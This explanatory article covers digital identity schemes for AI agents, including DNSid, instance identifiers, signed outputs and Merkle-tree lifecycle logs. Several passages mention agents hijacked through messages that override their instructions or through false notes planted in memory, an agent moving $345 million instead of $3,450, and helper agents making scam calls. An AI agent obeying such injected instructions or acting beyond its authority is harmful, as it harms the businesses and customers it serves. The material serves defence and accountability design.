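# Birth certificates for AI agents: how verifiable digital identity works and where it stops

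## What is a birth certificate for an AI agent?

A birth certificate for an AI agent is a signed digital record that an organisation makes when it creates the agent. The record gives the agent a unique identifier, binds that identifier to a cryptographic key, and names a responsible party, which is the person or organisation accountable for the agent. Here, an agent is an AI model together with its instructions, tools and the software that runs it, and it can take actions for someone, such as paying an invoice or ordering parts. Since 2024, researchers, domain-name companies, standards bodies and governments have proposed ways to issue, check and withdraw these records, but most of the specifications are still drafts.

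The need for birth certificates arises when one company's AI agent contacts another company. Infoblox's *A Hypothetical*, a blog post from a vendor of domain-name technology, describes a firm called Beacon that receives a request for proposals from a purchasing agent at a firm called Acme. If the request carries only Acme's name, Beacon's staff can read the text and see the network address that sent it, but they cannot tell who built the agent, which company runs it, whether anybody at Acme asked it to buy anything, or who will pay if the order is a mistake. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocol that connects the internet's separate networks, joined the advisory council of one project in this field in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*, he was drawn in by questions about what authority agents have, where they got it and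 who is accountable.

The difficulty is smaller inside a single company, because the company's own systems issue the accounts. An agent may have one identity in the staff access system, another with the cloud provider and a third in the software that schedules its processes. Each identity works only within the system that issued it, so none of them helps Beacon.

The problem can also appear months later. *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, a draft technical specification (Ihsanullah, 2026), gives the example of an agent that signs a financial report, delegates some work to other agents and then shuts down. An auditor who wants to know which organisation was responsible, and which key was valid when the agent signed, has to rely on whatever records the platform kept.

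### Where the phrase comes from, and how far the comparison holds

The phrase began as marketing by Identity Digital, an American company that runs internet domain endings such as .llc and .studio. On 27 April 2026 the company launched DNSid, the scheme that Ihsanullah's draft specifies. In its press release, Identity Digital (2026) called DNSid "essentially a birth certificate" that every other system can recognise. The trade site Domain Name Wire reported that the company was billing the product as "Birth Certificates for AI Agents" and had applied for trademarks. The draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, and the IETF has not adopted it.

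Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, spoke about Zero Trust at a Defense Intelligence Agency conference in Tampa on 10 August 2026. Zero Trust is an approach to security in which a network trusts no user or device by default and grants each one as little access as possible. Cossa argued that agents strain this approach because they need broad access to work independently. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) described the emerging requirement as a digital birth certificate for agents as well as for people and devices, but that description is the reporter's paraphrase. The article quotes Cossa as saying that agencies must "start with a common identity system", which his office plans to begin piloting this autumn. Two days later, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) repeated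 the paraphrase almost word for word and ended the passage with "Cossa said". He may well have used the phrase "birth certificate", but neither article quotes him doing so.

Identity Digital draws a fairly modest comparison with birth certificates. A person needs a birth certificate to get the documents required to open a bank account or pass through airport security, but the certificate alone is not enough for either. An agent's certificate would likewise be its first credential (a signed statement an agent can present about itself), and its other credentials would depend on it. DNSid keeps a record of an agent's identifier, its owner, any transfer to a new owner and any revocation (withdrawal of the record before it expires). Identity Digital states that DNSid does not authenticate agents or enforce rules on what they do while running.

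Allie Kline, interim chief executive of the Identity Digital division that develops DNSid, takes the comparison further. In *Who owns that AI agent?* (Agentic Web News, 2026), she says that people need birth certificates to gain much of their independence, and that the same requirement should apply to every "first class actor" on the web. The article is wary of this comparison. The metaphor suggests that agents will become users of the web in their own right, while the company claims no legal standing for them and offers only a durable record of origin and ownership.

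The comparison with a human birth certificate fails most seriously because an agent has no body. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that birth certificates and passports assume a persistent subject, and that a living body provides one because fingerprints and faces stay with the same person for life. A human birth certificate can be vague about what it refers to because there is only ever one candidate. But anyone who has an agent's files can run a thousand copies of it at once, all with an equal claim to the certificate.

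Human and agent certificates also differ in two smaller ways. A civil registrar from outside the family issues a child's certificate, whereas under DNSid the responsible party signs the agent's record with its own key. The parents named on a child's certificate stop being responsible for the child at adulthood, while the party named on an agent's certificate is responsible for the agent as long as it runs, or until the party transfers it to somebody else. A vehicle registration would be a closer match.

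### The tools underneath

Agent certificates use the same few pieces of technology that secure ordinary websites.

A *hash* is a short string that a computer calculates from an entire file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, while "Hello", with a capital, gives a result that begins 185f8db3. The same input always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. If Acme publishes the hash of its agent's instructions, anyone with a copy of those instructions can check that no character has changed. Acme also needs a key, because a hash cannot show who published it.

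A *key pair* consists of two mathematically linked numbers or sets of numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. With the private key the owner can produce a *digital signature* on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature without being able to forge one. RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows the mechanism in small numbers. Let Acme's public key be the pair (33, 3) and its private key be 7, and suppose that the hash of Acme's message comes to 4. To sign, Acme raises 4 to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

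4⁷ = 16,384 = 33 × 496 + 16, so the signature is 16.

Beacon receives the message and the number 16. It raises 16 to the power 3, using the public key, and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 33 × 124 + 4, which gives back 4.

Beacon also hashes the message it received. If it gets 4, the signature matches. If someone altered the message and its hash is now 5, the numbers differ and Beacon rejects it. This toy version gives no protection because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys typically use a number with more than 600 digits, and nobody has a practical method for factoring a number that large with today's computers.

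Beacon can also test the agent live by sending it a random number that Beacon has never used before and asking the agent to sign it. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded answer, because the number is different each time. A correct answer shows that the other side has access to the private key. A thief who has copied the key would therefore pass the test, as would every copy Acme makes of the agent with the key inside it.

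Beacon still needs some way to connect a public key to Acme. The key can be connected to Acme's *domain name*, a unique, readable name such as acme-corp.example. Computers look up domain names in a worldwide directory called the domain name system (DNS). The organisation that registers a domain also controls every name beneath it, so Acme can call its billing agent billing-agent.acme-corp.example without asking anyone. Ihsanullah builds on DNS partly because registrants already have contracts with the companies that register names, and procedures already exist for disputes over who controls a name.

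The other half is a *web certificate*, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given domain name. A *certificate authority* signs it after checking that the applicant controls the domain, and browsers come with a list of trusted authorities. In Infoblox's story, Beacon's agent connects to a server under Acme's domain and receives a web certificate. It checks that the certificate is valid, has not expired and was issued by a trusted authority. In general, the party that signs a certificate, and so vouches for it, is called the issuer, and the party that checks it before dealing with the agent is called the verifier.

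After this check, Beacon knows that it has reached a server under Acme's domain, but not which agent behind that server wrote the request or whether Acme's buyers approved it. The check will also not help an auditor a year later. Ihsanullah observes that web certificates and live DNS records show who controls a name now, but cannot show who controlled it in the past once the domain has changed hands. An agent's birth certificate uses the same parts to tie an identifier and a public key to one agent and to the party responsible for it, and a log keeps the history.

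### Four separate questions

Beacon has four things to find out about Acme's agent, and it can succeed at any one of them and still fail at another. Writing about agent identity often treats one kind of check as if it were enough.

| Question | Usual term | What an answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Identification | An identifier, such as billing-agent.acme-corp.example, that refers to one agent only |
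| Can it prove it? | Authentication | A correct signature on Beacon's random number |
| What may it do? | Authorisation | A grant from Acme to request bids and spend up to a set limit |
| Who answers for it? | Accountability | The name of a responsible party that Beacon can reach, and if necessary sue |

Identity Digital's own sales example shows how easily identity can be confused with authorisation. An agent with permission to move $3,450 between accounts moves $345 million instead, through error or because someone has hijacked it, and without a durable record of ownership nobody can immediately tell who is responsible. With a certificate, the bank would know whom to call, but the payment would still have gone through. The loss comes from a failure of authorisation, and DNSid leaves authorisation to other systems. Ihsanullah draws the same boundary in a model of eight layers, numbered 0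 to 7, with DNSid in layer 1, authentication in layer 4 and authorisation in layer 5. Judging whether a responsible party is trustworthy or reputable is also outside the draft's scope.

The party responsible for an agent can differ from its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts in a given task. Often they are the same. But when a platform hosts agents for its customers, DNSid treats the platform as the accountable party, and the platform's internal records have to show which customer gave the order. Estonia's government, which plans to issue official identity codes to agents, also distinguishes the two. The prime minister's office, quoted in Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity*, says it must be clear "who is acting on whose behalf with what rights", and also who is ultimately responsible.

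Progress on these questions has been uneven. At a webinar in November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated how well existing public infrastructure supports the checks a government service needs to make before it lets an agent act. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports her ratings. She rated authenticating the person who approves an action, through a national ID system, as strong. Establishing whom the agent acts for was partial, and proving that someone may represent a company was weak. Confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built". These are one specialist's judgements about government services, but the survey of technical standards by Otsuka and colleagues found a similar pattern. Authentication was the most mature function, while authorisation worked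 in simple cases but failed when one agent passed authority to another, which passed it on again.

Good behaviour is not on the list at all. An agent can answer all four questions correctly and then delete a database.

### How firms identify agents today

Many companies do not yet identify their AI agents individually. Programs commonly access a service with an API key, a long secret string sent with each request. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which programs exchange data with a service. The service accepts requests from anyone who has the key, so when five agents share one, its logs record the same key for all five and nobody can tell from them which agent did what.

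Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey for Gravitee in which 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities of their own and 45.6% run agents on shared API keys. Taken separately, each figure is a rough sign that separate identities for agents are the exception. The figures may come from different questions, and neither appears in Gravitee's announcement of the survey. It is therefore doubtful that they belong to a single breakdown, as Otsuka and colleagues present them, with borrowed human logins making up the rest.

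Gravitee also has a commercial interest, since it sells a platform for managing AI agents, and its announcement relies heavily on alarm. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), the research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 IT executives and practitioners in December 2025. From this survey, Gravitee (2026) concluded that large British and American firms run 3 million agents, that 47% of these lack active monitoring and security, and that an estimated 1.5 million are therefore "at risk of going rogue". However, 47% of 3 million is only 1.41 million, and an agent that nobody monitors has not necessarily done anything wrong. Gravitee also found that 88% of firms had an agent-related security or privacy incident within a year, but this figure includes incidents that firms only suspected.

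Other surveys support the general picture, though they also come from the industry. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) that agents often borrow human or shared identities. Of the organisations surveyed, 43% relied on shared service accounts, which have much the same weakness as shared keys, and 52% used workload identities, a better arrangement that gives each running process its own credential, usually a short-lived one. A workload identity shows which process sent a request, but once the request leaves the company, it doesn't show whose agent the process belongs to. Another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which sells identity software, found that 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Only 18% were highly confident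 that their current systems could manage agent identities.

This weakness exists within firms as well as between them. More than two thirds of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

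## What does the certificate identify?

Suppose Acme also runs a customer-service agent. It licenses a language model from an AI company, adds instructions (answer politely, refund up to $200, pass legal threats to a human) and connects the model to its order database and refund system. On a busy morning, forty copies of this program run at once on different servers. Each copy deals with different customers, and all have Acme's permission to pay refunds. When Acme signs a certificate for "the agent", the identifier could refer to the licensed model, to the program Acme built with it, to one of the forty running copies, or to the role of paying refunds for Acme.

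Otsuka and colleagues treat these as four types of non-human identity, and warn that confusing them leads to solutions that don't fit the problem.

| Type | In Acme's case | Typical record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The licensed model | A hash of the model's weights, or the developer's published description | Until the developer retrains it |
| Agent | Model, instructions and tools as Acme combined them | A hash of the instructions, or a description that Acme publishes | A session or a task |
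| Workload | One of the forty running programs | A short-lived credential for that process | Briefly |
| Delegated | Permission to pay refunds for Acme | An access token, which is a signed grant of limited authority | As long as the grant |

Identifying only the model is too coarse for most purposes. Two deployments of the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) share one identity at this level, however differently they behave. The payment company that handles Acme's refunds could not tell Acme's agent from one that another customer of the AI company had built on the same model. Identifying a running process is too narrow, because the process may end the same day and its identity would not help an auditor next year. The delegated role is not really the same kind of thing, as Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge. A model, a configured agent or a process can each carry it, and Acme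 can move it from one agent to another.

That leaves the configured agent, which is probably what Acme's staff mean by "the agent". But Acme can change every part of it. Otsuka and colleagues limit identity at this level to a session or a task. Identity Digital, however, promises that a DNSid identifier will persist for the agent's full lifecycle, according to TechIntelPro's *Identity Digital Launches DNSid Identity Standard for AI Agents*. An identifier can only last that long if somebody decides how much of an agent can change before it becomes a different agent.

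### Treating one conversation as the unit

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules of this sort in some detail, but for a smaller unit. It assigns identifiers to instances, and defines an instance as an initial user and a history of interaction. One customer's chat with Acme's agent is an instance and the next customer's chat is another, even if the same computer handles both.

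The certificate identifies an instance because an instance's history affects what it does next. If a customer tricks Acme's agent at 10:05 with a message that overrides its instructions, the agent may still be following the customer's orders at 10:20 in the same chat, while its other chats continue normally. A verifier about to deal with that instance would want to know about that message. By contrast, information about the whole system, meaning the model and the software that runs it, should stay true whatever a particular user has typed.

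The definition assumes that instances cannot affect one another unless they interact or act on something they share, such as a bank account. For example, two of Acme's chats might both refund the same order. Chan and colleagues also mention a more obscure exception, in which software errors or shortcuts let one instance disturb the calculations of another running on the same chip.

Memory is a bigger problem. The basic definition leaves it out, according to a footnote in the paper, but many agents now save notes in one conversation and read them in another. If the customer at 10:05 gets a false instruction into those notes, it can reach every chat that opens them. Treating the notes as a shared object would preserve the definition, but most of an agent's instances would then fall under the exception.

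A new chat creates a new instance, which the deployer (the organisation that runs the system for its users) can easily notice. If a user saves a session and reloads it later, Chan and colleagues would tentatively keep the old identifier, because incidents from before the break still help explain the agent's behaviour. They would also accept a new identifier linked to the old one.

Regenerating a reply can split a conversation into two branches, because a user can ask for a second version of an answer and then continue from both. Neither branch has to affect the other, so each receives its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor. Instances can also be merged. For example, software might make two users' instances debate a question and give both users the result. The merged instance receives a new identifier because each user can keep running the original alongside it. A composite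 that one user assembles from several instances receives a new identifier for the same reason, and that identifier can link to those of the parts.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, can change how the model behaves in every conversation. A fine-tuned version therefore counts as a new system, linked to the one it came from.

The rulings on reloading and branching do not fit together neatly, because both operations start from the same saved history. If Acme loads that history once, after the original has stopped, the resulting instance keeps the original's identifier. If the original is still running, or if Acme loads the history twice, there are two instances that can diverge, so they need separate identifiers. Whether an instance is the old one or a new one therefore depends on what else is running, which a verifier talking to it cannot see.

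Chan and colleagues offer a partial answer: if identifiers link to their ancestors, it matters little exactly where one instance ends and the next begins, because a verifier can follow the links to the same relevant history under either definition. This seems right, but it depends mostly on the links, which users can avoid. A user can paste an old conversation into a new chat instead of using the reload button, or build a private system on top of two of the deployer's instances, which the deployer will see as two ordinary customers. A deployer could search for such cases by comparing a user's inputs across instances, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and think it may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

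They also don't settle how far a verifier should follow the links. A problem in one branch may matter to someone using the other, and a descendant's later failures may reveal a fault that its ancestor already had.

### Three ways to form an identifier

Chan and colleagues suggest a two-part string, system_identifier:instance_identifier. All instances of a system share the first part, and the second is unique to each instance. Acme's agent, for example, might have acme-support-3:7f29c1 in one chat and acme-support-3:b80e44 in the next. A record attached to the string holds other information, such as past incidents or the identifiers of ancestors and descendants.

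A second design calculates the identifier from the agent's description. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, want outsiders to be able to check that an output came from the declared agent even if the company hosting it is dishonest. Their *Agent Identity Document* (AID) lists the agent's core, which is the language model that does its reasoning, and each of its tools. Every entry has two parts, a description of the component and the information that a verifier needs to check its outputs. The identifier is the hash of the whole document:

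ID = Hash(serialize(AID))

Here "serialize" means writing the document out as one fixed string of characters, so that everyone who hashes it gets the same result.

Because the identifier is a hash of the document, any change to the document produces a new identifier, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Grigor and colleagues give two sample documents for a trading agent. One lists a version of GPT-4o and the other a version of Claude Haiku. The documents also list different releases of the software used by an outside notary, which witnesses the agent's exchanges with the model provider. Updating the notary software alone would give the agent a new identifier.

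The samples have no separate field for the agent's instructions, but the fuller one contains a hash of the code that builds each request to the model. If Acme keeps its instructions in that code, even correcting a comma in them changes the identifier. If the code reads them from somewhere else, Acme could raise the refund limit from $200 to $20,000 and the identifier would stay the same.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a related but stricter design, which puts a hash of the model's parameters and its software version into the identity record, so any change to the model voids the identity. Acme could not calculate this hash itself for a model it uses only through another company's servers. The AID samples instead give the model's name and version as text, which doesn't prove that the running agent matches it.

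The remaining option is a name that somebody assigns, such as support.acme-corp.example. In Ihsanullah's DNSid draft, the DNS records for the name point to the agent's keys, its lifecycle log (an append-only record of events such as key changes and retirement) and its operational status. Acme can replace a key and update the records without changing the name. The name is not calculated from the model or the instructions, so changing them doesn't affect it either.

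A domain name usually leads to a server, but here it has to refer to an agent. *ApertoID* (2026), another draft specification that uses DNS, binds the identity to the agent rather than to the server's web certificate, because several agents may share one server and one agent may run across several. One name can therefore legitimately cover programs running in many places.

### One agent through five changes

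The designs differ most clearly in how they treat an agent that changes. For example, the payment company, as the verifier, recorded in March that Acme's agent had refunded one order twice, and since then it has looked up the agent's identifier before paying out. Over the following months, Acme restarted the agent from its saved conversations, copied it to handle a sale, raised its refund limit, moved it to a new model and had it start a helper agent that checks delivery records.

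| Change | System-and-instance string | Hash of the description | Domain name | What the verifier loses if the agent counts as the same | What it loses if the agent counts as new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from saved conversations | Same | Same | Same | Any sign that there was a break, when someone could have altered the saved history | The record of earlier incidents |
| Copy | New instance, linked to the original | Same | Same, unless Acme assigns another | The means to tell which copy acted | The original's history, if the link is missing |
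| New instructions | Probably the same | New only if the description covers them | Same | Warning that earlier tests may no longer apply | A continuous record, even after a trivial edit |
| New model | New system half | New | Same | Warning that a different model now makes the decisions | Knowledge of what the agent did under the old model |
| Helper agent | New instance, linked to its parent | Not yet covered | Acme's choice | The means to separate the helper's acts from its parent's | The route back to the parent, if the link is missing |

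The string's entry for new instructions is an inference. Chan and colleagues don't say what should happen in that case, but they class an agent's standing instructions as information attached to an identifier, not part of it. They also say that a change of model should change the system half, but not whether a conversation already in progress would keep its instance half.

The higher refund limit may matter more to the payment company than the new model, since it directly affects how much money a mistake can cost. Yet it's the change that all three designs can miss. The company would have to ask for the instructions, or at least a dated hash of them, and Acme may have good reasons to keep the text private.

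The change of model exposes a weakness in each identifier. The domain name stays the same, so a payment company that relies on it alone might go on trusting test results for a model that Acme has stopped using. The hash changes, so a company that relies on it sees a new agent. The double refund in March is tied to the old hash, and the new agent starts with a clean record unless somebody has recorded a link between the two. Acme might do this innocently, but a dishonest operator could do it at any time by changing a single character in the description. Replacing the domain name would have the same effect, although both names would still lead to Acme if they were subdomains of its main domain.

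Agents with the same configuration have the same hash, so it can't be used to tell them apart. All forty copies share one hash, and so would an agent at another company that used exactly the same document. This suits Grigor and colleagues, who want an agent's identity to depend on its configuration and not on who hosts it. But a birth certificate also has to name a responsible party, and a hash of the configuration doesn't include one.

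Helper agents are the least settled case. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent starts several others to make scam phone calls, perhaps through different deployers. Each helper's identifier links to the original agent, so investigators can trace a call to the user. They can't use these links if a deployer doesn't issue identifiers or the user runs the helpers privately. Chan and colleagues suggest that telephone services could refuse agents without identifiers. Even where the links work, they claim only that identifiers would save investigators time, since tracing network addresses might lead to the same person. *VET Your Agent* limits its framework to a single reasoning core that calls its tools one after another, and leaves agents that work in parallel or in hierarchies to future research.

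An assigned name seems the best basis for a birth certificate, because Acme should still have to answer a complaint about March after changing its model in April. But the payment company learns very little from the name about the agent it is dealing with today. Acme could combine the designs by using the domain name as the permanent identifier and adding a dated hash for each version of the configuration and an instance identifier for each conversation. The payment company could then look up who is responsible for the agent, what it consisted of on a given day and which conversation produced a disputed refund, though it would still depend on Acme to record every change.

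### Why the identifier can be unique and the agent cannot

Identity Digital describes each DNSid identifier as globally unique, and TechIntelPro repeats the claim. This is reasonable for the identifier itself, because the domain name system allows only one registration of a given name at a time. Identifiers in the other designs can be effectively unique too. A deployer can generate instance identifiers long and random enough that they will practically never repeat, and two different descriptions will practically never have the same hash.

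However, these promises are about strings, and many things can use the same one even if the string itself is unique. Chan and colleagues compare their identifiers to the tail number of a particular Boeing 747. A tail number is useful partly because the registry gives it to only one aircraft, and partly because aircraft are hard to copy. A fraudster would need to get a second 747 to paint the same number on it, whereas Acme can copy its agent, including the private key, in seconds.

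Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential cannot prove that an agent's identity is unique across instances, and that cryptography cannot distinguish copies of the same files and keys. One agent could therefore pass for hundreds in a vote. Special hardware makes copying harder. A protected area of a processor can provide signed evidence of the code it is running, and an issuer can tie a credential to that evidence. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that an operator can replicate these protected areas across machines. A key that could never leave one chip would restrict copying further, but it would identify the chip rather than the agent. Acme's agent would lose its identity whenever it moved to another server, and forty copies on the same server could still share the key.

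If the payment company only wants to know whom to call about a double refund, a name that covers forty copies is enough, because it still leads to Acme. The company needs to tell the copies apart when it wants to block one that a customer has hijacked and keep the others working, or to know whether two approvals came from two agents or from one agent twice. Acme could promise to give every copy a separate name and key. The payment company could check that each name is different, but it would have to take Acme's word that only one copy was using each name and key.

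## How is a certificate issued and checked?

Anyone can type billing-agent.acme-corp.example into a message, so the name alone does not prove that an agent belongs to Acme. Acme has to issue a certificate that lets a stranger tell its agent from an impostor, and the stranger has to know which checks to run.

Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that a scheme must stop. In their design, the deployer typically writes the record attached to an instance's identifier, and anyone who interacts with the instance receives it.

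- *Tampering:* an attacker changes the record on its way to the recipient, for instance by deleting an incident.
- *ID spoofing:* an attacker writes a false record and claims that the deployer wrote it.
- *Instance spoofing:* an attacker takes a genuine record and presents it as belonging to their own instance.

Instance spoofing is probably the hardest to notice, because the record is real and nobody has altered it. An encrypted connection protects the record from tampering in transit. The deployer's digital signature protects against ID spoofing if the recipient can reliably learn the deployer's public key. Chan and colleagues suggest countering instance spoofing by tying the record to what the instance produces. They base this on C2PA, a standard for attaching claims about origin to images and other content.

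### Signing the identifier and the output together

Suppose an AI company hosts Acme's customer-service agent and, as the deployer, signs what the agent produces. The agent asks the payment company to refund $180 on order 5512. The deployer signs the instance's identifier and the full text of the request together. The payment company receives the identifier, the request and the signature, and checks them with the deployer's public key.

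The deployer has to sign the identifier and the whole output together, with one signature. If the deployer signed only the identifier, anyone who had received one message could copy the signed identifier and attach it to a request for $9,000. Signing the identifier and the request separately would not help much, because an attacker could combine the identifier of a well-behaved instance from one message with a request by a hijacked instance from another, and both signatures would still be valid. If the signature covered the identifier and only the first line of the request, an attacker could rewrite the rest.

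Someone could still send the same signed request again the next day. The payment company can spot the duplicate only if the signed text includes something unique, such as a request number.

The signature also fails if anyone edits the output, even for a good reason. Suppose the agent writes its request in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, and leaves out the closing brace. Acme's software adds the brace so that the payment company's system can read the request. That one character changes the hash, so the signature check fails. The payment company cannot tell from the failed check whether the edit added a brace or changed $180 to $1,800. Software that shortens or translates an agent's output, or quotes one paragraph of it, also makes the check fail.

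Acme could sign the repaired version itself, but then the payment company would have to trust Acme about what the agent originally wrote. Acme could instead send both versions, which would let the payment company compare them but would also show it everything in the original.

Chan and colleagues add that the recipient has to trust whoever wrote the record, which no signature can guarantee. They leave aside both this trust and the accuracy of the record, since a deployer can sign a record that contains an honest mistake.

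### How Acme issues a DNSid certificate

In Ihsanullah's DNSid draft, by contrast, the responsible party signs a lasting record about the agent, and the agent can sign messages with its own key.

Acme, for example, has a billing agent that sends out invoices. It publishes the agent's record as a text entry in the domain name system (DNS), under the name _dnsid.billing-agent.acme-corp.example. The label with the underscore keeps the record separate from other text entries for the same name, and email systems already publish keys in much the same way. The record is short and mostly points to other places, because keys can be long and DNS entries should be small. Every item except the version has a two-letter tag.

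| Tag | What it contains | In the billing agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| v | Version of the format | DNSid1 |
| gi | Domain of the responsible party | acme-corp.example |
| ek | Where to find the responsible party's public key | A file on acme-corp.example |
| ku | Where to find the agent's public key | A file on billing-agent.acme-corp.example |
| lr | Where to find the agent's entry in the lifecycle log | Entry 3 of the log Acme uses |
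| su | Where to find the agent's current status | A page on billing-agent.acme-corp.example |
| sg | The responsible party's signature | A long string of characters |

A verifier must reject a record if any of these seven is missing. Acme can also add optional tags, such as ka=30d to have verifiers refuse the agent's key once it is more than 30 days old.

The signature covers every tag except sg. Acme puts the other tags in alphabetical order and joins them with semicolons, without spaces, so that Acme and the verifier work from the same string. The version must come first in the published record, but it comes last in the signed string. Tags that a verifier's software does not recognise are still part of the signed string, so nobody can add or remove one without invalidating the signature.

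Acme uses its key to sign the record and most entries in the log. The agent uses its own key to sign messages and answer challenges from verifiers. A thief who copies the agent's key can impersonate the agent but cannot sign a changed record. Stealing Acme's key would let a thief sign a false record, but not answer a challenge as the agent. Ihsanullah requires verifiers to reject any record in which the two keys are the same.

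The first version of the draft, *DNSid* (2026), which appeared among the IETF's drafts in April, used one key for both jobs. Anyone who stole that key from the running agent could also have signed a changed record and new log entries, but would still have needed access to Acme's domain to publish the record.

Issuing the certificate under the June version could go as follows:

1. The agent's software generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
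2. Acme's own system sends the software a random challenge. The software signs it, and Acme checks the signature.
3. Acme writes an *issuance event*, which contains the agent's name, Acme's domain, both public keys and the time. Acme signs it with its own key, and the agent's software countersigns the same text with the agent's key.
4. Acme enters the event in a lifecycle log.
5. Acme publishes both public keys, the status page and the signed DNS record.

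Nobody outside Acme has to approve any of this, although other schemes rely on an outside issuer.

Ihsanullah describes the countersignature as the agent's consent to having Acme as its responsible party. That consent means little if Acme runs the agent and controls both keys. The countersignature matters more when two organisations are involved. For example, a contractor might run a payroll agent at payroll.contractor.example that Acme has agreed to answer for. Acme's signature stops the contractor from naming Acme as the responsible party without permission, and the countersignature stops Acme from claiming an agent without the consent of whoever holds the agent's key.

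Issuance also need not happen when the agent is created. The April version tied it to the first creation of the agent's identity, but in the June version the agent and its key can already exist, so "adoption certificate" would be a more accurate name than "birth certificate". Acme could, for example, register an agent that has been running for two years.

### The lifecycle log and its proofs

DNS shows only the current record. The log is supposed to show what happened before, and it's only useful if nobody, including the company that runs it, can change or delete an entry without being detected. Many such logs use a *Merkle tree*, which combines the hashes of all the entries, pair by pair, into a single hash called the root.

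In this example, a log has four entries, with hashes 12, 7, 45 and 30. The first three record the issuance of certificates to Acme's purchasing, support and billing agents, in that order, and the fourth records a key change for the purchasing agent. A toy rule combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 5, adding the results, and taking the remainder after division by 101.

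Entries 1 and 2: 3 × 12 + 5 × 7 = 71, which gives 71.

Entries 3 and 4: 3 × 45 + 5 × 30 = 285 = 2 × 101 + 83, which gives 83.

Root: 3 × 71 + 5 × 83 = 628 = 6 × 101 + 22, which gives 22.

The operator signs the root, 22, and publishes it. To check whether the billing agent's issuance event is in the log, Beacon gets the event and two numbers, 30 and 71, from the operator. Beacon hashes the event and gets 45. It combines 45 with 30 to get 83, then 71 with 83 to get 22, which matches the signed root. This is called an *inclusion proof*. If somebody had altered the event so that its hash was 46, Beacon would have got 37 instead of 22 and rejected the event.

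Beacon did not need to see the other three entries. The saving is small with four entries but large in a real log, where about 20 hashes (640 bytes with SHA-256) can prove that one entry is among a million. A real log also needs a secure hash function like SHA-256, because anyone could find a false entry that satisfies the toy rule.

A related proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose the operator adds four more entries, whose combined hash is 50. The new root is the remainder when 3 × 22 + 5 × 50 = 316 is divided by 101, which is 13. Beacon kept the old root, 22, so the operator only has to send it 50. If Beacon's calculation gives the newly signed root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. The IETF's specification for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates, defines both kinds of proof.

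A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to Beacon and the other to an auditor. Each version would pass every test, and only comparing the roots would expose the difference. Outsiders can guard against this by checking the log and signing its roots too. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for a new kind of web certificate, puts these signatures in the certificate, together with an inclusion proof. Ihsanullah's draft leaves the outside signatures optional. It also lets the responsible party choose the log, so Acme could run the log of its own agents' history. The log may be private, although the draft recommends a public one for agents that deal with the open internet.

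A more immediate problem is that the draft lists the properties a log must have but does not specify an actual log, and its proposed register of log types starts out empty. Somebody still has to define the format of entries and proofs for a particular log. Until then, Beacon can check Acme's log entries only if the two companies have privately agreed on a format.

### How Beacon checks the billing agent

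Beacon receives an invoice for $18,400 with details of a bank account. The sender claims to be billing-agent.acme-corp.example. Assuming that Beacon's payment software can read Acme's log, it would proceed like this:

1. **Read the record.** The software looks up _dnsid.billing-agent.acme-corp.example. There must be exactly one text entry, it must start with the version, and none of the required tags may be missing. The agent's name lies under acme-corp.example, which agrees with the domain given for the responsible party.
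2. **Check Acme's signature.** The software fetches Acme's public key, which has to come from acme-corp.example or a name beneath it, over a connection with a valid web certificate. It rebuilds the string of tags and checks the signature.
3. **Connect to the agent.** The software opens an encrypted connection to billing-agent.acme-corp.example and checks that the web certificate is valid for that name.
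4. **Check the issuance event.** The software fetches the event from the log and verifies both signatures. The agent's name, Acme's domain and Acme's key must match those found in steps 1 and 2. The key that the agent uses now must either be the one in the event or follow from it through a series of recorded key changes. The log also shows the age of the current key, so if the agent has used it for 41 days, Acme's 30-day limit obliges Beacon to reject it.
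5. **Check the status.** The status page must list the agent as active, and the answer must be recent enough to satisfy Beacon's own rules. If the page does not load, the result is "indeterminate", and Beacon may try again but must not treat the agent as active.

Step 2 alone does not protect against an attacker who can alter DNS answers on their way to Beacon. The attacker could replace Acme's record with one that names attacker.example as the responsible party and is validly signed with the attacker's key. Beacon could detect the switch with DNSSEC, a system for signing DNS answers. Ihsanullah recommends DNSSEC but does not require it, and describes the result without it as "reduced assurance". If a domain uses DNSSEC and the signatures fail verification, Beacon must discard the record.

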